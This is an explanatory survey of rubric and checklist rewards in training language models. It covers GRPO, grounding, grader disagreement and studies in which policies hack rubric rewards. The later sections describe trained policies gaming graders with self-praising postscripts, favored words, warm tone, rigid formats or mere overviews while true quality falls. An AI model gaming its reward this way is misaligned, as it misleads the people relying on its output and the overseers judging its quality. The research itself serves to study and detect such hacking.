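# Rubric and checklist rewards: between checked outcomes and overall judgment

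## What rubric rewards are and what they are compared with

A rubric reward is a training score for an AI model, based on a written list of criteria. A grader, which may be a person, another AI model or an ordinary program, marks which criteria the model's response meets, and the marks are combined into one number. Schools have long graded essays this way. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the word "rubric" to educational measurement and sort rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions such as accuracy and tone, and an atomic rubric, commonly called a checklist, asks only yes/no questions.

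Researchers who study how AI models game their rewards often compare rewards based on checked outcomes, such as the right answer to an arithmetic problem, with rewards based on someone's overall opinion of the response. Rubric rewards somewhat resemble both, so they are hard to classify.

### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt. A grader scores each one, and that score is the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with another prompt. The algorithm receives only the score from the grader, so if a response scored well for a bad reason, the policy still learns to produce more responses like it.

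Much of the work on rubric rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO takes the rewards of all the responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each response. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a maths question and one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalizes the policy for drifting too far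 from a reference copy of the model.

### Outcome rewards, judgment rewards and hacking

An outcome reward comes from a check whose result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the response. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, where a rule compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, its code ran against a prepared suite of tests. A second rule, with equal weight, rewarded the required layout. People chose the questions and wrote the tests, but their opinions of the responses did not affect the results. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

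A judgment reward comes from a person's or a model's overall opinion of the response. In the simple version that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used as a baseline, an AI model reads the prompt and the response, then rates the response from 1 to 10. The rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the reward. A different rater might give the same response a different reward. A less direct version trains a separate "reward model" to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer, then uses its predictions as the reward. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 such comparisons to make DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, more helpful on general questions.

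Both kinds of reward are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what the developers want. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which OpenAI quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In tasks such as summarizing text, OpenAI's researchers could typically train a policy until it had moved about 10 nats (a unit for how much its spread of likely answers has changed) from its starting point before true quality began to fall. Moving that far by picking the best-scoring answer from a batch would take batches of around 60,000 answers.

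Past that point, the reward goes up while the quality it stands for stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition is stricter because it requires true performance to get worse. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that almost no proxy qualifies when a policy may mix its actions in any proportions, because two reward functions can then be unhackable with respect to each other only if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance.

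When DeepSeek's researchers trained against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined. They responded by not using reward models on reasoning tasks and by limiting preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that outcome rewards can be exploited too. A check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it, so a model can get full marks by guessing or by writing out reasoning it never used. They argue that every reward leaves out some information about what people want, and that what is left out depends on the kind of reward.

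### A rubric reward, worked through

Gunjal and colleagues write the rubric reward as a weighted average. Each criterion has a weight w, and a mark c that is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than a prompt with seven. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives negative weights to criteria that describe faults. A response that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of that weight, and the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

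Suppose a user asks, "I've had a cold for three days. Should I take the antibiotics left over from last year?" The policy writes two answers. The cautious answer explains that antibiotics do not work on colds, recommends rest and fluids, and tells the user to see a doctor "if things get worse". The thorough answer makes the same points and lists the symptoms to watch for, but it also gives a dose in case the user decides to take the pills anyway.

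| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics do not work on colds | 4 | met | met |
| Names at least two symptoms that call for a doctor | 3 | not met | met |
| Suggests a way to ease the symptoms | 1 | met | met |
| Gives a dose for the leftover pills | −2 | avoided | committed |
| Points out of 10 | | 7 | 8 |

The cautious answer scores 0.7, and the thorough answer, which includes the dose, scores 0.8. If these were the only two answers in the group, GRPO would turn the scores into advantages of −1 and +1. It would do the same with scores of 0.79 and 0.80, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up even a small gap. When scores are this close, one contestable mark or weight can decide which answer training favors.

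### Grounding

Grounding is how far facts, rather than someone's opinion of the response, determine a reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) draw a related distinction between "grounded rewards" and "human prejudgement". In prejudgement, an expert decides whether an AI system's action was good without waiting to see its consequences. A grounded reward comes from the environment. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A tutor's might come from exam results, and a materials project's from measured tensile strength. Silver and Sutton object that prejudgement limits performance, because a system cannot discover a strategy better than its raters can appreciate.

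A reward is grounded if it measures a consequence, whether the signal comes from a person or an instrument. In the essay's example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe gives a prejudgement. Reports of pain and fatigue are also grounded. Silver and Sutton also let people influence which consequences count. They sketch a reward function that selects and combines signals from the environment to suit the user's goal, and corrects the selection over time based on the user's satisfaction.

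The antibiotics rubric is entirely prejudgement by that test, since the grader marks advice that no patient has yet followed. It does somewhat better by the broader definition, because whether an answer contains a dose is a fact about the text, and two doctors who disagree about the answer's quality will still agree on that. So a reward can depend on facts about a response but give no information about its effects, which is the main reason rubric rewards are hard to classify.

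Grounding also does not settle whether a reward targets the right thing. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to that essay, accepts the essay's forecast of the kind of AI to come but strongly disputes that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare.

### Where opinion gets in

Opinion can enter a rubric reward at four points: writing the criteria, weighting them, marking them, and combining the marks.

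Opinion first enters a rubric when its criteria are written. This stage is the easiest to overlook because the score doesn't show that a criterion is missing. Removing the dosing item from the antibiotics rubric gives the thorough answer a perfect 1.0, against 0.63 for the cautious one, even though the grader's marks on the remaining items stay the same. Having an AI model write the criteria doesn't remove the opinion. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, so their rubrics carry over whatever the reference got wrong or left out, along with the model's judgment of which parts mattered.

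Rubric weights depend on judgment, even though they look technical. If all four antibiotics criteria count equally, both answers score 0.75 and GRPO gets no signal to favor either one. Equal weighting is also a judgment, and often a poor one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives cases in which several small points of style together outweigh factual correctness, and others in which overlapping criteria reward the same merit twice. The alternative is for someone to choose the weights. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, combines 129 criteria by a fixed formula, and the paper describes the formula's constants as "set by judgment". When every criterion applies, the weights run from 0.08% of the score for the correct file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

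Experts also disagree about how much each criterion in a rubric should count. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compares the weights in expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. Across the 48 rubrics where this comparison was possible, the average correlation was 0.195, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48, so those rubrics tended to give more credit for items the panel rated less necessary. The panel's ratings are opinions too, but if weights only recorded how much each criterion matters, two groups of informed people should agree more closely than this.

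Marking involves plenty of opinion. The cautious answer mentioned seeing a doctor "if things get worse". A lenient grader might accept that as naming the warning signs, which would raise the answer's score from 0.7 to 1.0, above its rival's. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked the same 2,793 items and agreed on 78.5% of them. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini passed the response and Claude failed it, which looks more like a difference in strictness than random error.

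The quality of the grader matters a great deal. Mahmoud and colleagues tested five candidate graders against a reference panel of three stronger AI models, which they use to check the training grader and do not treat as ground truth. On medical prompts, the best candidate agreed with the panel's majority 92.6% of the time and the worst 61.9%; 37.1% of all the worst candidate's marks were passes on items that the panel failed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that training with a different grader produces a meaningfully different policy even when the rubric stays the same. Other criteria leave no room for judgment, such as whether a file ends in ".xlsx", which a few lines of code can check.

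The weighted formula above is explicit aggregation: the grader marks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the marks. In implicit aggregation, the grader sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score, so nobody can inspect how it weighed the criteria. Explicit aggregation still requires choosing a formula. Subtracting points for a fault instead of awarding points for avoiding it makes no difference under GRPO, because on any one prompt it only shifts and rescales every score by the same amounts, and GRPO's averaging and dividing cancel both changes. Other choices can reverse which response wins. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers training models to answer questions about images, a confirmed fault cancels all the credit a response has earned. Under that rule, the thorough answer drops from 0.8 to zero and the cautious one wins easily.

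### From principles to propositions

Researchers trained language models with written criteria before they called such criteria rubrics. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic used a list of on the order of ten principles, which it called a constitution and which the researchers say they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way. A model wrote two responses to a harmful request, and a model then judged which was better according to one of the principles. Thousands of these choices were used to train a preference model, whose score became the reward for harmlessness. Anyone could read the principles, but the policy received only a single overall score.

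Two years later OpenAI moved the written standards into the reward itself, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers thought that an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful" left the AI grader too much discretion, so they broke their policy on unsafe requests into propositions. Each was a yes/no statement about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, says that the model can't comply, or criticizes the user. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The researchers then added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the output of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

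The researchers cut the task this small because, in their experience, AI graders did better on one narrow question than on a general rating against a long policy. They still needed a good grader, since accuracy on responses they had labelled by hand ranged from about 44% for the smallest grader to about 94% for the largest.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and had a computer find weights that put them in the order their policy required. In their tests, these weights led to fewer needless refusals than hand-picked ones. The weights still depend on opinion, though less obviously than hand-picked ones, because the ranking they must reproduce is a matter of opinion.

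Human evaluators found that the resulting model avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and avoided refusing harmless requests 97.0% of the time. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures, so it was safer but refused about 15% of harmless requests. Mu and colleagues did not expect the method to carry over easily to subjective tasks such as writing a high-quality essay, where the propositions are much harder to define.

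Gunjal and colleagues later applied the approach to medicine and science, using a separate rubric for each prompt. By September 2026, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* listed human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics as three varieties of reinforcement learning.

Giving rubric rewards a third name doesn't much help an experimenter who has only two arms (the groups an experiment compares). Suppose one arm trains on outcome rewards and the other on judgment rewards, to learn which produces more reward hacking. It isn't clear which arm the antibiotics rubric should go in. A text search could nearly settle one of its criteria, but marking another takes some medical knowledge. Anyone can check that the score was added up correctly, but the score also depends on weights that someone chose.

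## The case for counting rubrics as outcome rewards

The argument for putting the antibiotics rubric in the outcome arm is that a rubric is closer to a suite of software tests than to a reviewer's opinion. A rubric replaces one vague question, "Is this a good answer?", with several narrow ones that a grader can check. Its criteria can also include facts from an expert or from a reference answer (a good answer prepared in advance), so the grader only has to look for those facts in the response.

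Training on outcome rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and some researchers already use that label for training on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues call their method "rubric based RLVR" and describe its criteria as "structured verifiers". *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has "Rubric Rewards for RLVR" in its subtitle, although its abstract contrasts qualitative criteria with correctness that software can check.

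### An examiner with an answer key

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) make the argument most fully in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They used an AI model to turn roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The grader also received the response, rubric and passage, which the researchers liken to "an examiner with an answer key". This lets the grader check facts against the passage instead of relying on memory, while preventing the policy from copying the passage.

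They also argue that separate criteria improve the reward itself, for example by giving partial credit. A pass/fail check can return only two values, while the four criteria in the antibiotics rubric have 16 possible combinations of results, which give 11 different scores. Early in training, when no response is fully right, GRPO can still learn from the one that gets the most right.

Adding up several marks also reduces random error. If each mark carries an independent random error with variance τ², the variance of the error in the reward is

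τ² / M, where M = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

With equal weights, M is the number of criteria. The antibiotics rubric has weights of 4, 3, 1 and 2 (ignoring the minus sign), so M is 100/30, or about 3.3. The typical random error in the reward is then about 55% of the error in a single mark. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that systematic errors do not average out. If a grader scores confident prose too high on every criterion, the total keeps the whole bias.

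Partial credit and lower random error do little to show whether a rubric belongs with checked outcomes or overall judgment. A rating from 1 to 10 also gives partial credit, and averaging several such ratings also reduces random error, but the result is still an average of opinions. The answer key matters more because it bases the marks on something outside the grader.

In the experiment, training raised the average rubric score on unseen questions from 26.1% to 71.7%. A model trained instead to imitate answers drawn from the same documents reached 41.8%. The same grader scored both the training and the test, so some of that gain may come from learning what that grader tends to reward. Tests with fixed answers are better evidence. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, rose from 24.2%, about what guessing would give, to 32.3%. On GSM8K,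 which has school maths problems, it rose only from 84.5% to 85.4%.

These figures come from a single training run. Bhattarai and colleagues also did not train a policy with a grader that had the same passages but gave one overall score, so we can't tell whether the passages or the rubrics produced the results.

### Separating the list from the reference answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* comes closer to separating them. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o used these answers to write the rubrics, which averaged 7.5 items, near the minimum of 7.

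The instructions to the rubric-writing model require that a non-expert be able to mark every item without looking anything up. One sample criterion is "Identifies non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive modality for ureteric stones." A grader who has never heard of ureteric stones (stones in the tube between kidney and bladder) can still mark it, because the criterion contains the medical knowledge. For multiple-choice questions, the instructions suggest an item that requires the response to state clearly that the final answer is, for example, (B). Such an item is effectively an outcome check, and it is the strongest support for counting rubrics as outcome rewards.

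During training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded them, and GRPO updated the policy. Explicit aggregation gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.8. With implicit aggregation, the grader gave each response a single rating from 1 to 10. Two baselines used Likert scores (ratings on a fixed scale) without a rubric. In "simple Likert", the grader rated each response from 1 to 10 unaided, and in "reference Likert", it rated the response against the reference answer.

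The most informative comparison used prompts from HealthBench, a test of AI models' answers to health questions. Both rubric policies in the comparison used implicit aggregation.

| HealthBench score after training | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric, one overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric, one overall rating | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The grader saw the reference in the top row, while only the model writing the rubric saw it in the bottom row. The reference alone added 7.8 points and the rubric alone added 8.1. If the two gains added up in full, using both would have brought the score to 39.8%. It reached 35.9%, so the gains overlap considerably, and adding either one to the other raises the score by only about 4 points.

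Gunjal and colleagues wrote in their preprint that even the weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" reference Likert. The gap is 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, because what looks like the same recipe, with o3-mini's rubrics and reference answers, scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. Human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, slightly below the AI-written ones that drew on references.

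Writing out a rubric seems to help even when the model that writes it knows no more than the grader. When GPT-4o-mini, the grader itself, wrote the rubrics without references, the trained policy still scored 32.7%. Rubrics from a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%. The gain from o3-mini's rubrics may come partly from knowledge the grader lacks, but these results suggest that this part is small.

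But HealthBench favors rubric-trained policies because it scores answers against criteria that clinicians wrote, and a policy that has learned to cover the items on one list is well prepared for another. The gains were smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which is scored with an answer key. In the preprint, the best rubric policy answered 38.6% correctly, the reference Likert policy 37.8% and the simple Likert policy 34.1%. For the rubric and reference policies, the standard deviation over four runs was about 4 points, several times the gap between them. The best rubric variant's relative gain over simple Likert in the preprint was 13% on GPQA-Diamond and 28% on HealthBench. In the version Gunjal and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the gains were up to 7% and 31%.

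### Whether a rubric helps a grader pick the better answer

Gunjal and colleagues also tested the graders directly. They took HealthBench prompts that came with an ideal answer vetted by clinicians and had OpenAI's o3 make each answer worse, for example by dropping a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People then screened the rewritten answers to confirm that they were worse. The preprint used 4,203 such pairs, and a later version of the paper used 3,027, after the researchers removed prompts they needed for other tests.

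Graders ranging from a 3-billion-parameter model to o3-mini rated both answers from 1 to 10. With a rubric, they more often rated the ideal answer higher, and the smallest graders improved most. Rubrics written without references also helped, but less.

Gunjal and colleagues describe this as better alignment with human preferences, which overstates the result. In each pair, one answer was a deliberately damaged copy of the other, often with specific content removed of the kind rubric items cover. The clinicians' ideal answers probably also served as the references, in which case the best-performing rubrics came from one of the two answers being compared. The test does show that a weak grader can use a list to notice missing material. It is weaker evidence that a list helps when each answer has different strengths.

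The benefit of adding a rubric also differed between graders of different sizes when they supplied the training reward. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter grader from the same family, the score rose only from 24.9% to 25.0%.

### Grounding without a list

If the reference answer is what ties a rubric to the facts, a grader can get that benefit without a rubric. In Reference Likert, for example, the grader rates a response from 1 to 10 with a reference answer to consult. Few people would call that rating an outcome reward just because the grader had seen a good answer.

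Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement on its own in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asking whether graders with references can act as "soft verifiers". Eleven AI graders compared pairs of responses from five datasets in which people had marked the better one. With a reference answer and careful instructions for using it, the graders agreed with the human labels 79.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.7% for the researchers' best prompt without a reference. The instructions mattered, since two earlier methods that supplied a reference with less guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%.

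References also raised agreement between graders from 76.6% to 81.4% of cases. This matters for grounding because an outcome check should give the same result whoever runs it. By this measure, references move graders some way toward an outcome check, but the graders still disagree on nearly one pair in five.

References also helped in training. Shi and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its own judgments of its responses. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model scored 73.1% when it had judged with references and 67.5% when it had judged without them. The improvement was large for coding and maths, but smaller for creative tasks in one of the two models they trained. This fits the idea that a reference helps most where there is a fact to compare.

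However, a reference is only as grounded as its source. Most of the references in those experiments came from stronger AI models, GPT-4o for the grading tests and DeepSeek-V3 for the training. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) goes further by having a model write a "pseudo-reference" and then derive yes/no criteria from it. The paper calls each criterion "verifiable", but here that can only mean that a grader can answer yes or no. A rubric based on a model's own best guess can look exactly like one based on a clinician's vetted answer, and its marks will look equally objective.

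### A verifiable reward as a rubric with one item

Gunjal and colleagues also offer a formal argument, which they label Remark 1. Take the weighted-average formula for a rubric reward, use a single criterion with a weight of 1, and let the mark be the result of comparing the response with a known answer. The formula becomes

reward = c₁ = match(known answer, response)

which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. That is an ordinary outcome reward, so rubric rewards, in their word, "subsume" RLVR.

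The algebra is correct, but it shows only that every such outcome reward is a rubric reward, not that every rubric reward is an outcome reward.

The formula also requires only that c₁ be 0 or 1, however the grader arrives at that mark. If c₁ is 1 whenever the grader judges the response good overall, the formula still holds, and the result is a judgment reward. Gunjal and colleagues also allow marks between 0 and 1, which makes their own simple Likert baseline a rubric with one item. By the same reasoning, rubric rewards subsume judgment rewards too. Remark 1 shows that the formula can describe both arms of the experiment, so it gives no reason to place rubrics in either one.

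Gunjal and colleagues do not claim the converse. Directly after the remark, they say rubrics suit settings where correctness "may not be strictly verifiable", and in their introduction they call rubrics "a middle ground between binary correctness signals and coarse preference rankings". *Autorubric* describes rubric rewards in a footnote as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable", unlike the programmatic checks used in RLVR.

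Their best-performing method, implicit aggregation, is even harder to call an outcome reward. Its instructions tell the grader to "Consider all rubrics holistically". The grader has better guidance than in simple Likert, but the reward is still its overall opinion of the response.

Explicit aggregation, which marks items separately and adds them up, fits the idea of many small checks much better than implicit aggregation does, but it did worse. In the preprint's main medical comparison, simple Likert led to a HealthBench score of 24.9% and reference Likert to 31.6%. With o3-mini's rubrics, explicit aggregation reached 25.6% and implicit 31.1%. With GPT-4o's rubrics, they reached 29.8% and 31.9%. Explicit aggregation therefore gained less than 1 point over a bare rating with o3-mini's rubrics and about 5 points with GPT-4o's, and both times it scored below a single rating made with the reference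 in view. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a grader balances the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can. That may well be right, but it would mean that the method worked better when the grader had more room for judgment.

### Checklists that programs help to mark

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback. It scores each checklist item separately and uses programs for some of the scoring.

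To build the checklists, the researchers had four Qwen models of different sizes answer each of 130,000 real user instructions, producing answers of varying quality. A much larger Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, then listed the ways such answers could fail, as yes/no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. When the large model instead wrote a checklist from the instruction alone, the checklist tended to repeat the instruction. In a manual review of 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the failure-based checklist in 56% of cases and the other kind in 38%.

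The large model also did the grading. It scored each item 25 times from 0 to 100, and the researchers took the average. When the model was highly confident that code could check an item, such as whether a text contains a given word, it also wrote a program to do so. The researchers then averaged the program's result, 100 for a pass or 0 for a failure, with the grader's average. If a required word was missing but the grader's average was 90, the item would still score 45. The grader's judgment therefore makes up half the score even for the items most like outcome checks. Other researchers deliberately keep criteria checked by programs separate from those graded by models.

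Combining the programs with the checklist grader helped in practice, because the programs did not always check what mattered. When one user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, one response was a jumble of several languages. The program gave it 100 and the checklist grader gave it 0. An AI judge without a checklist also gave it 100, the same score it gave the correct translation.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained the policy with direct preference optimization, which makes it more likely to write the better response in a pair. They used the weighted checklist score to choose the better response and kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They repeated the training with other ways of choosing the better response: two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and a plain AI judge, the same 72-billion-parameter model giving 25 overall scores without a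 checklist.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Plain AI judge | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

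The checklist was the only reward that did not lower the model's score on any test. It did best on the first three tests, which measure whether a model follows detailed constraints like those a checklist spells out. Skywork did better on the two general tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. On IFEval, where programs check the constraints, the checklist raised the score by only 0.1 points under strict scoring and 2.3 under looser scoring.

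The comparison with the plain AI judge is the best evidence here that itemizing helps, because the same model graded both times. The programs don't explain the difference on FollowBench, since the checklist policy still scored 73.8 without them, against 70.3 for the plain judge. Using only the programs gave 73.6, and using both gave 75.3.

However, for a policy that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, using the programs lowered its FollowBench score from 55.3 to 51.7. If checklists worked because they resemble outcome checks, removing the programs, which are their most outcome-like part, should not have helped.

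The checklists were also worse than the reward models at predicting which of two responses people prefer. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, a standard test of this, the checklists were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork. On reasoning questions, they were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 98.1% for Skywork. Evidently, a reward can train a better policy even when it judges individual responses less accurately.

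Gunjal and colleagues suggested that separate, readable criteria might be harder to exploit than a reward model's opaque score, but they didn't run a controlled test. Mahmoud and colleagues later found extensive hacking under rubric rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues saw an early sign of such hacking in their first experiments, where policies trained on the checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can mention every item on a checklist and still be of little use to the person who asked.

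To stop the policy from exploiting a list of narrow questions, they had to add a broad "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. For this requirement, the grader makes an overall judgment of whether the response addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and whether it matches the context in qualities such as professionalism and friendliness.

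## The case for counting rubrics as judgment

A test suite normally gives the same code the same result every time, but an AI grader with a rubric may not. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small repair to Django, a web framework, which needed a new default for the permissions on uploaded files. Fourteen AI systems submitted patches. Twelve changed the setting in effectively the same way as the reference solution, and four of those twelve changed nothing else. A grader marked the patches against a rubric without running any code, and it gave three of those four a score of 0.76 and the other 0.24.

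The argument for putting rubrics in the judgment arm starts from cases where someone chose the criteria by opinion, a model decides whether a response meets each one, and training rewards the policy for whatever that model accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues, a Scale AI group that includes Gunjal, wrote in 2026 that rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives". Outcome rewards are proxies too, so this alone doesn't make rubrics a form of judgment. Their stronger point is that the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training grader applies it, which may not be what the rubric's writer wanted.

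Even the usual standard for an objective criterion depends on opinion. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for law and finance, experts wrote the criteria and weighted each from −10 to 10. Every criterion had to be objective, meaning that most readers should agree on whether a response meets it. That is a sensible rule for rubric writers, but the result of a test suite doesn't depend on whether readers agree.

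### Marks that change when the response doesn't

The same grader can also change its mind about the same response. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR^2*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mark each response five times on each criterion. Let q be the probability that the grader passes a given response on a given criterion. The variation in the marks across a group of responses then splits into two parts:

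variance of the marks = variance of q across responses + average of q(1 − q)

The first part comes from the differences this grader sees between the responses, and the second comes from the grader's inconsistency. With only one mark per response, nobody can separate the two.

Suppose the policy writes the cautious antibiotics answer twice, and the grader might accept or reject "if things get worse" as naming symptoms. If it accepts the phrase in one copy and rejects it in the other, the copies score 1.0 and 0.7. In a group of two, GRPO gives these identical answers advantages of +1 and −1.

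Criteria that the grader marked inconsistently made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench prompts. When the researchers removed the randomness from the grader's sampling, its marks became more stable, but its agreement with human experts fell by more than 15%, which suggests that a reward can be repeatable and still be an opinion.

### Quality plus bias plus noise

Random inconsistency mostly slows training down, because luck favors different responses on different occasions. A bias favors the same feature every time, so the policy can learn it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as a sum:

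score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers everything the grader rewards apart from quality, such as length or flattery. In this model, reward hacking means training raises the average bias term but not average true quality.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias only shifts a grader's scores by a constant, so it can't make the reward rise while quality falls. GRPO cancels such a shift anyway. But suppose a grader adds 0.5 only to answers that end with a kind wish, and only the cautious antibiotics answer does. Its score rises from 0.7 to 1.2, above the other answer's 0.8, and the policy learns to end with kind wishes.

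### Training against a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody can observe the three terms separately. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training setup in which they add the bias themselves. One grader, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, gives each response a "clean" score from 0 to 1 based on its rubric. A second grader, using the same model, checks for one chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present. The policy, the much smaller Qwen3-4B, learns from the sum, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

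They trained on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench. On each they tried four biases in separate runs:

- **Favored words**, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- **Tone**, meaning blessings and similar warm phrases.
- **Self-praise**, such as a postscript declaring that the answer meets the user's needs.
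- **Format**, a rigid structure that on VerInstruct had three parts.

Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings, where the reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or levelled off. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the researchers suspect the feature was too rare for the policy to encounter in the time available.

To date the start of hacking, the researchers looked for the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. They also used the first 60 steps, before any hacking, to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response contained the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A response counted as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. A ratio above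 1 means that the feature tended to accompany successful responses.

| Training data | Added bias | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Favored words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Favored words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
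| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

The VerInstruct policies were tested on IFBench, a set of instruction-following tasks, and the others on held-out HealthBench prompts. Without any added bias, training raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All three hacked VerInstruct policies scored below the untrained model. On HealthBench, the policies that learned to use favored words or a warm tone kept some of the gain from training, and only the self-praising policy fell below its starting score.

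The damage didn't always lower the scores given by an AI judge. On Arena-Hard, where such a judge compares answers to general questions, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 and the policy trained without bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge happened to favor the hacked style.

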